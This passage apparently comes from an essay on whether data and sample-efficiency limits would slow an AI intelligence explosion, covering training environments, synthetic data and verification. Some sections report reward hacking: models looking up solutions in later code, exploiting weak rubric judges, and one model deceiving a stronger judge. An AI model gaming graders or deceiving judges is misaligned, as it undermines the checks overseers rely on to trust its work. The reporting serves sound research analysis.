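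Davidson also concludes that if progress has sped up, either AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected or research effort produces more progress than Davidson expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Someone who doubts that AI has helped much therefore has to believe that ordinary research has become more productive. Either explanation would make a software intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, though Davidson still thinks one may or may not happen.

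But an explosion would have to happen with a nearly fixed stock of chips, and no company has been in that position. Companies may have used larger training runs to find methods that work only at large scale, and adding chips has kept experiments from becoming scarce as labour grew.

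## The data that models are trained on

More chips let a company run more experiments and train larger models, but it also needs data to train them on. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes shortages of amount, quality and coverage. Suppose a company wants an AI system that can build financial models in Excel. If the company has too few spreadsheets to train the system on, it has a shortage of amount. If it has plenty, but mostly by students, it has a shortage of quality, because the system will learn to work like a student. If it has thousands by experienced bankers, but only as finished files that don't show how anyone built them, it has a shortage of coverage, which more finished files wouldn't fix.

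### The stock of human text

The amount of data is the easiest of these to estimate. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected companies to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how much text companies use to train each model. Many train a small model on more text than would be ideal for its training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. If companies used five times the ideal amount, the text would run out in 2027.

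Such forecasts have been wrong before. In 2022, the same group estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that companies would run out in 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can read the same text several times with little loss. These findings raised the estimate at least tenfold.

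Running out would not stop progress at once, because a company can train larger models on the same text. The usual scaling law has separate terms for the size of the model, $N$, and the amount of text, $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

In the Chinchilla scaling law, the last two terms are roughly equal when a company balances model size and training text well. If the amount of text, $D$, can't grow, a larger model can shrink only the middle term, so it can remove at most about half of the avoidable loss. Halving the avoidable loss normally takes about 100 times as much compute. Villalobos and colleagues likewise find that larger models alone can provide the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off.

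*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes the leading companies as already moving from a shortage of computing to a shortage of text. But it also argues that existing text is underused rather than exhausted, since models learn more from a document if they also see it in other forms. For *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on web pages that a small model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. The best share of rewritten text rose with the training budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. The largest model they trained also predicted text better than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute.

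Another test used only 5 billion tokens of human text and a rewriter trained on that same text. Models of up to 3 billion parameters still did better with the rewrites than with any number of passes over the original. But rewriting a third of the text with a model as large as the one in training adds just over a fifth to the compute needed. So companies can partly make up for a shortage of text by spending more on compute. The test runs were at least a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. Rewriting also helps much less with coverage, since a tutorial made from a web page contains little information that wasn't already in the page or the rewriter.

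### What companies pay for data

When public text doesn't cover a skill, companies pay people to demonstrate it or buy *reinforcement learning environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring that a model practises on. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people who build or use these environments about prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives pay rates for experts, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the Chinese market.

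| What a company buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of a lawyer's time | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| An hour of a former investment banker's time | about $150 | Forethought |
| A record of one user's actions in an app | $150–$440 | Huxiu |
| A full record of one piece of office work | about $1,500 | Huxiu |
| One practice task with a grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
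| A simple working copy of a website | about $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A close copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing. The companies also make data themselves, which by some guesses uses around 20% of their computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, though that figure covers more than environments.

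Mercor, one of the largest data sellers, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts. A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. At $150 an hour, that would buy about 2.7 million hours of work, equivalent to 2,700 people working full time for those six months. Davidson warns that such revenues overstate the amount of expert work because they include less skilled labour. Even 2,700 people is a small number compared with the professions they come from, so something other than the supply of lawyers and doctors must make good data hard to produce.

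### How a training environment is made

An environment is anything a model can act in, such as a folder of code or a working copy of Airbnb. A task has an instruction, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a *grader* that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely.

At Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that makes coding tasks, one engineer builds each task, usually in about a week. The engineer looks for something the best models do badly, writes an instruction, and then writes the grader, which is usually a mixture of program tests and a list of criteria for an AI judge. Tests are reliable, but they only work if the instruction spells out many details. An AI judge is more flexible, but may give the same work different scores.

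The engineer spends most of the week checking the task. This involves having models attempt it, reading the records, and working out whether each failure came from the model or from a flaw in the task. In one of Mechanize's examples, a model was instructed to push its work to the main branch. It pushed the work to its own copy of the project, but the grader checked the original and gave it zero. After each correction to a grader, models have to attempt the task again, which can take a long time. AI already does part of this work, but more AI labour can't eliminate the wait for those attempts to finish.

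Graders also have to withstand *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Models have done this by looking up the solution in later versions of the same code. Mechanize estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, more than most tasks cost to buy. A company that buys a cheap but faulty task can therefore waste more on computing than it saved on the purchase.

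Tasks also stop being useful as models improve, so people have to keep writing harder ones. Common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success, but at 0.1% the chance is 6%. Once a model passes about 70% of the time, a company may discard the task.

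This gives some support to the argument in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has an interest in the claim as the head of Mercor, which had just raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. AI companies are also becoming choosier about the data they buy. Huxiu reports that they now measure what each dataset adds to a model, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found to be disordered.

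People in the industry disagree about why production can't grow faster. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that his company needs experts who are very good at attacking AI systems, and that there are few of them. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may, for example, have a language model do the work they are paid to do themselves.

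Hand-made tasks are unlikely to be enough in either case. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, but the 35 people at Mechanize would finish only about 1,700 a year if they all did nothing but build them. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that a typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, far too few to train on, so researchers are trying to generate environments automatically.

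### Data that AI makes for itself

*Synthetic data* is training material that AI generates. It works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. A model can attempt a million problems while a program tests the answers and keeps the correct ones. The next model trains on these correct answers, which are better than the first model's average answer.

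The quality of the checker matters more as the problems get harder. The table shows what share of the kept answers are correct if the checker keeps every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Checker keeps no wrong answers | Keeps 1 wrong answer in 100 | Keeps 1 wrong answer in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

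A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers is good enough for problems that the model solves half the time. But on problems at the edge of the model's ability, more than 90% of the answers the checker accepts would be wrong.

Models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output tend to get worse, which researchers call *model collapse*. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, demonstrated this with a small model that draws handwritten digits. After they trained it on 500 real images and retrained it 40 times on its own drawings, its digits were badly degraded. When a checker removed the poor drawings before each round, it supplied information that the 500 images lacked, and the final digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

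They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining ends at the checker's best estimate. If the checker is slightly wrong, a poor model improves for a while and then stalls, while retraining worsens a model that was already closer to the truth than the checker. A stricter checker changes how quickly this happens but not where it ends. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the checked part of a synthetic dataset was far better than unchecked synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

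In medicine or science writing, no program can test whether an answer is good, so companies often have an AI judge score answers against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model this way in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and had three stronger judges review the scores. With a weak judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. On medical questions, the share of newly credited points that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. Often the rubric had asked for two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that contained only one.

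With a strong judge, the share of wrongly credited points stayed between 15% and 21%. But a strong judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, reports that on 78.4% of prompts, AI judges comparing whole answers without a rubric preferred the answers the model gave before training. After training, its answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Such judges can be fooled too. In another experiment in the survey, a model learned to write answers that won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test by deceiving the stronger judge that was supposed to catch it.

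### Two slowdowns

Davidson accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research taste. The argument that data won't stop an explosion starts from a later point, when AI systems working alone would make about as much research progress as people working alone.

From that point, progress comes mainly from better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. Davidson therefore doesn't expect the amount of data to matter much, but does expect poor coverage and quality to slow progress.

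Training data is scarce for methods that AI has just invented. Language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a successor to the transformer, models will at first have only that system's description to learn from, and a few papers aren't enough for models that need so many examples. The system would have to write a large and varied collection of examples, or companies would have to improve how models learn. Davidson calls this burden a "paradigm tax". It disappears once models can learn from as few examples as people do.

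Good data becomes scarce once it has to be better than the best human work. So far, companies have improved their data by filtering out poor material and paying experts to demonstrate what they know. To go beyond the best experts, AI has to create better examples from scratch, running for a long time on scarce chips to produce each one. Davidson thinks this is possible because people can already set problems that they can't solve but whose answers they can check. It would still be slower than copying skills that people already have.

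In Davidson's example of an intelligence explosion, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if a lack of data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

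### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

The example assumes that data slows every step by the same percentage. Davidson argues that no step above human level can draw on human material, so the lack of it makes the second step no harder than the first. This is true, but AI also has to make a replacement for the human material, and that could get harder from one step to the next.

A fixed delay would have a very different effect from a fixed percentage. Suppose writing the examples for each new method and retraining on them always takes two months. The table extends Davidson's example to more steps, each taking a quarter as long as the last if there is no handicap.

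| Months for each step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Every step takes two months longer | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.06 |

With the fixed delay, acceleration soon ends. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on AI getting faster at making and using training data about as quickly as it gets faster at research. This is plausible for writing the examples, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models. It is less certain for retraining, which may involve delays that don't get shorter.

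Even a percentage handicap could stop acceleration if it grew from step to step. Progress in the example accelerates so sharply that the handicap would have to quadruple at each step, which seems unlikely. A smaller increase would stop a milder acceleration. With a return to research effort of 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates before they allowed for compute, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes at best about 11% less time than the last. A handicap that grew by 12% per doubling would cancel that speedup. With a return of 1.9, their highest estimate, the handicap would have to grow by 39% per doubling.

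The paradigm tax seems more likely to shrink than to grow, since a company keeps the examples it has already made and its models should get better at learning. Whether the quality problem grows depends on the checker. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrongly credited points grew during training under a weak judge but stayed level under a strong one. Their strong judge was much more capable than the model it scored, but an AI system at the frontier has no more capable model to judge it. If its checker never improved, Yi and colleagues' result suggests that progress would level off at the limit of the checker's knowledge.

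Davidson is right about quality only if checkers improve along with the models or are reliable from the start. Some are reliable from the start, such as programs that test code, which work just as well when the code is better than any person could write. Experiments can do the same job in AI research, because they show whether a new training method lowers the loss on unseen text. But these checks use experiment compute, so AI researchers may relieve a shortage of data only by making the shortage of chips worse.

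Davidson also considers the opposite possibility, that AI progress might speed up after passing the human level. This could happen if improving data has been getting steadily harder as the data approaches the best human work, because past rates of progress would already include that slowdown. Davidson thinks this is less likely, because making data from scratch is a different kind of work from collecting it from experts.

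### Experience nobody has recorded

Tom Reed's objection, that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten, applies to an earlier stage, when AI systems are still learning to do research. Being able to learn from fewer examples doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed told the publication Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to gather enough data to begin. He said the first attempt would fail, and people would still have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed suspects that such delays would prolong an intelligence explosion by several years.

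TSMC is a better example for chipmaking than for a software explosion, which needs little new hardware. AI companies can study their own research directly, and Davidson expects them to find where their systems fail at it and turn those failures into training tasks. This could quickly produce many records of everyday research, but few of rare decisions. If a company starts a large training run every three or four months, five years of recordings contain only 15 to 20 examples of people deciding what should go into one. Reed also expects automated researchers to be especially poor at inventing new paradigms, and Davidson's argument depends on them doing this to improve sample efficiency.

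A reader commenting on Davidson's essay raises the related objection that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an explosion may be impossible until AI can learn from about as little experience as people do. Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. Without them, AI could get by through constant checking and a lot of extra thinking. This may be enough to start an explosion. If AI research then moves beyond what people can follow, their help will be much less useful, and the AI will need taste of its own.

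### Getting better at the tests alone

Reed (2026) looks at skills outside AI research and argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that practice needs a source of real problems. The internet contains actual programming work, but for most other jobs it contains only writing about the work. Reed compares training on this writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, a language model can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly.

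Simulations don't solve this, because an AI system can't tell whether it has simulated a job correctly if it doesn't yet understand the job. Sometimes the missing information doesn't exist anywhere. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that people reveal what they want through what they do in a market, so no amount of intelligence in a data centre can work it out beforehand. An isolated system could only improve against tests it had set itself, so its scores would approach superintelligent levels while its ability to run a restaurant or design a useful drone barely changed.

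Existing tests have some of these problems. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using one version of the test, and a review of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for data that looks almost identical to them.

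But a flawed test can still produce real progress. Suppose a company makes 1,000 versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score, and that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real ability. If both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the test and still 1.6 above it in real ability. Real progress stops only if the link between score and ability breaks down as training goes on. This happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. On a separate test of medical answers, the model improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the judge's scores kept rising.

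Reed's argument is weaker for work that can be judged by tests that are hard to fake. Such tests include loss on unseen text, the speed of a program and the validity of a proof, and they cover much more of AI research than of restaurant management. Reed also makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. AI research ability could therefore grow explosively even if Reed is right about most other work. The resulting AI systems would then have to learn that other work by being used in the economy, one field at a time. Davidson expects this to take little real-world data, assuming that learning methods developed on digital tasks also work elsewhere.

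### Months or years

Davidson expects data to at most double the length of an explosion, which would extend the five months in the example to no more than ten. He guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within another year. Transformer reports that sceptics expect the necessary breakthroughs to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer. Reed doesn't doubt that superintelligence is possible, and thinks the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years.

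The two sides are closer on what happens before an explosion. Davidson agrees that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned in one environment continue to transfer poorly to others, since companies might then have to build training data for most parts of the research process. Davidson doesn't estimate the length of that delay. Some of the years Reed expects could therefore pass before the explosion begins, which would be consistent with Davidson's estimate of how long the explosion would last.

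## How much people and models learn from the same experience

How long a lack of data holds AI back depends partly on how much data models need. People learn most of what they know from far less data than models do. A learner's *sample efficiency* is how much it learns from a given amount of data or experience. Researchers usually compare two learners by how much each needs to reach the same level of skill. By that measure, people range from as efficient as today's AI systems to millions of times more efficient, depending on the skill and on what counts as experience.

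### Words and miles

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Leading open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. That is 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's estimate for a person. The essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

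The driving comparison varies even more. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. The table uses an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

| What counts as the teenager's experience | Teenager | Waymo's cars | Tesla's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice | 20 hours | 330,000 times as much | 17 million times |
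| All waking hours up to age 16 | about 80,000 hours | 80 times | 4,000 times |

Patel estimates the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000, even counting the teenager's childhood. That fits Tesla's miles, but it fits Waymo's only if one adds the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation. Miles are only a rough guide to training data, since a company doesn't have to train on all of them. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also still a poor driver, and the software has to be better than that before a company can put it in thousands of cars on the road.

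### What people know before they start

People also seem to learn quickly because they already know a lot. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) with a simple platform game. Players assume ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. When the researchers disguised the objects, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became almost random. A trial-and-error learning program, tested on a smaller version of the game, did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them.

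Evolution supplied some of this head start, but the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. Its roughly 3 billion letters hold less than a gigabyte of information, while the largest models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the brain's learning process and good goals for it to pursue. If so, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but the comparison is still fair, because a better learning process is what AI companies are looking for.

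Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk. By the essay's estimate, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information by age 12 as a frontier model's training text contains. But Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind miss nearly all of this information and are just as intelligent. The volume of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the difference.

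Size explains some of it. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in the largest models, and larger models need less data. The Chinchilla scaling law puts a limit on this effect. Because its size and data terms are about equal in a well-balanced model, making the model infinitely large lets the data term double without raising the loss. The data term shrinks roughly as $D^{-0.3}$, where $D$ is the amount of text, so the model could manage with

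$$2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$$

times less text. Patel gets the same answer and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether. The saving is bigger for a model that is too small for its data, as the ones in cars probably are. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, so part of Tesla's appetite for data may come from the size of its computers.

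Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which an AI system gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did. In reply, the essay's author gives a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is nearly 900 times as long as a teenager's practice, but less than a quarter of a teenager's waking life. So even this author, who wants to explain the gap away, expects part of it to remain when an AI system learns a physical skill.

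### Learning from the prompt

For some tasks, models already learn from as little experience as people do. A language model can pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual once. This is called *in-context learning*: the model's weights stay the same, but the text in the prompt changes how the model processes what follows. It is reasonable to compare this with an educated adult learning something new, because both the model and the adult did their general learning beforehand.

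That can't be the full explanation, because companies still need to buy so much data. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to teach an already trained model a single skill. One data firm advertised for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

Sample efficiency may be several different abilities. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, another online essay, calls it "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities". Its examples include learning to drive, finding the rule in a visual puzzle from a couple of examples, settling into a new job, and spotting the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. Models have become much better at the puzzles. A new job is harder for them because it requires building on weeks of experience, and a model loses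 what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson expects learning from the prompt, called in-context learning, to improve enormously, but thinks models will need to keep a running store of internal representations instead of a list of words.

A company can tolerate very inefficient learning when many copies of a model use the same skill. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, and a million copies then do the work, the practice per copy is a thousandth of what a person needs. The inefficiency is harder to tolerate when a job exists at only one firm, or changes before the company has finished training the model for it.

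### What a pass or a fail can teach

During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word, because it predicts the next word and then receives the right one. In trial-and-error training it may write thousands of words, or take hundreds of actions, and get back only a pass or a fail. Information theory sets a ceiling on what that result can teach. If the chance of success is $p$, the result carries on average

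$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits but hardly ever happens, while a failure carries about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain anyway. The average is 0.08.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Time per bit if an attempt takes 10 seconds | Time per bit if it takes two weeks |
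|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10 seconds | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 21 seconds | 4 weeks |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 2 minutes | 25 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 15 minutes | 3.4 years |

Even a very low success rate is tolerable for a short programming exercise. Patel says a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of about 13,300 years of games against itself, by the LessWrong essay's estimate, while a person can become competitive in under a year.

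Long tasks don't allow many quick attempts in a row. A company can run the attempts in parallel, but if a thousand copies of a model each spend two weeks on a task with a 1% success rate, their pass-or-fail results provide at most 81 bits of information in total, from 38 years of combined running time. None of the copies can use what the others found out, because they all finish together. And when a two-week project fails, a single bit isn't enough to identify which of a thousand decisions was the bad one. These bit counts are upper limits, and real training will usually get less.

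More detailed feedback can give a model much more information per attempt. Suppose a task has seven independent parts, and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It gets all seven right once in 128 attempts on average. A grader that reports only whether the whole task succeeded provides 0.07 bits per attempt, while one that marks each part separately provides 7 bits, about a hundred times as much. A demonstration can provide even more. At the LessWrong essay's rough figure of 4 bits per token of text, a 1,000-token worked solution contains 4,000 bits, though many of them concern wording rather than the solution. Patel adds that demonstrations can get a model started on tasks it would otherwise always fail.

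Experiments in AI research give fairly detailed feedback. Testing a new training method may take days, but it produces a precise loss for every kind of text at every stage of the run. Finding out whether a whole research programme was worth pursuing takes much longer, and the answer is closer to a pass or a fail.

A program can also get by with fewer real attempts if it learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises inside those predictions. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where a person scores 1, its median score was 1.29, and it beat the person on 15 of the games. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game. Earlier programs trained on recordings used 100 times as much data and did worse.

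Byrnes objects to counting this as human-like efficiency. AlphaZero played 40 million games of chess against itself, and Byrnes argues that a comparison with a brain should count those games even if they happened "in its head". This is a good objection if the question is how close AI is to human learning. But a company with plenty of chips and few real attempts can easily run more imagined games, so the real ones matter more to it.

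### Training on a child's ration of words

Some researchers have tried to close the gap in language. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the harder track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 edition. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, and several studies find that they handle grammar much as adults do at that age.

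*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from the first three editions and from related work. The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's combined answers score 96%.

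The gap looks small partly because the models had advantages that children lack. Most of them were trained on the same text several times, up to the ten passes that the rules now allow. A third of GPT-BERT's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT learned some things indirectly from that model's far larger training data. The small models also did badly on the constructions that children master after hearing very few examples, which are the ones linguists find most interesting. On a test of these, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

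Making the training text more like what children hear made little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as ones trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Ordering the text from easy to hard brought no consistent gain. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, which suggests that the learning method matters more than the choice of text.

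AI companies have a milder version of the problem, with trillions of words and more computing than they can use on them. Rewriting web pages, as Roberts and colleagues did, is one way to get more out of the same text. The simplest is to repeat it, and four passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over four times as much. The LessWrong essay describes two more elaborate methods:

- Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a training set and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used that model to produce new documents. Their 3- and 6-billion-parameter models got up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much fresh text would have brought.
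- Lee and colleagues (2026) began training with no language at all. Their model first predicted patterns on a grid, each generated by a different hidden rule. After 160 million tokens of this it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

If test scores rise by the same amount with every doubling of text, Yang and colleagues' 60% is equivalent to having about six times as much text. These gains are useful to a company running out of data, but tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap. The essay also predicts that the improvements requiring little computing will run out, after which companies will have to use extra computing to increase sample efficiency. In a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips barely grows, they would have to divert that computing from other uses.

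Learning methods have not been improving especially fast, either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of old and new methods and datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from methods is about 24% a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold improvement would take more than 50 years. The comparison is loose, because they measured savings in computing rather than in data, and some methods help only in larger models. But Davidson, who expects an explosion to compress many years of progress into one, also says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

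### Would a better learning method work in every field?

If AI researchers found a much more efficient way to learn by working on programming and mathematics inside a data centre, Davidson thinks it would also work for nursing or running a warehouse. Davidson says that people who doubt this confuse the training method, which transfers well, with the trained network, which transfers badly. A network that has mastered chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero used the same training method to master both games. Researchers invented the Transformer for language, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna.

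Davidson's three examples are good evidence that a method developed in one field will work in another, but weaker evidence that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had to play millions of simulated games of Go to learn Go, and transformers that handle images need huge collections of images. Only the brain learns from little data across many fields.

EfficientZero V2's efficiency varied widely even among similar tasks. After two hours of practice at the game Asterix, it scored 62,000, compared with 8,500 for a person. After the same amount of practice at Private Eye, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. Much of real work is more like Private Eye than Asterix, because a Private Eye player has to explore for a long time before earning any points.

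Davidson's plan allows for this. AI companies could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and convoluted government IT systems, and discard it if it fails. Human learning evolved without any such test. If a method passed, Davidson thinks collecting the remaining data would be quick. A thousand people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience per occupation. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the person in that role. Firms might also refuse to share what they know, though Davidson expects most to accept deals that reserve the resulting AI for their own use.

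In June, Patel was the best-known person arguing the other side. Transformer quoted Patel's view that models need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. If every skill needs its own examples, automating AI research doesn't automate anything else. But even then Patel left open whether automated researchers might solve the problem, and in November concluded that they would. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

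The main reason was that AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that AI research also depends mostly on persistence and connecting ideas, because companies care whether a method works, not whether anyone understands why. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) made nearly the same argument about transfer as Davidson. Engineers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the method now helps in many other fields.

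Patel still thinks today's models are worse than people at almost everything; for example, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel has revised the forecast of how soon AI will find something better.

Patel now argues that most improvements in data have come from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without knowing the subject. This doesn't fully answer the old worry, because the finding comes from the study with Han, which covered only pretraining. The lawyers and bankers whom companies hire mostly supply material for the later stages of training, and that was the data Patel had in mind in June.

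A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody still has to define a score worth improving, and that this is most of the work. Patel suggested some scores, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That score measures sample efficiency directly and a computer can calculate it, so it would give automated researchers a clear target, as long as the set was varied enough to include more games like Private Eye.

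Nathan Lambert, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), remains unconvinced, for a different reason. He agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering of large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments much easier. But he does not expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature". On this view, faster engineering won't be enough to find a new learning method, so it hardly matters how well one would transfer.

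## Experiments in the physical world

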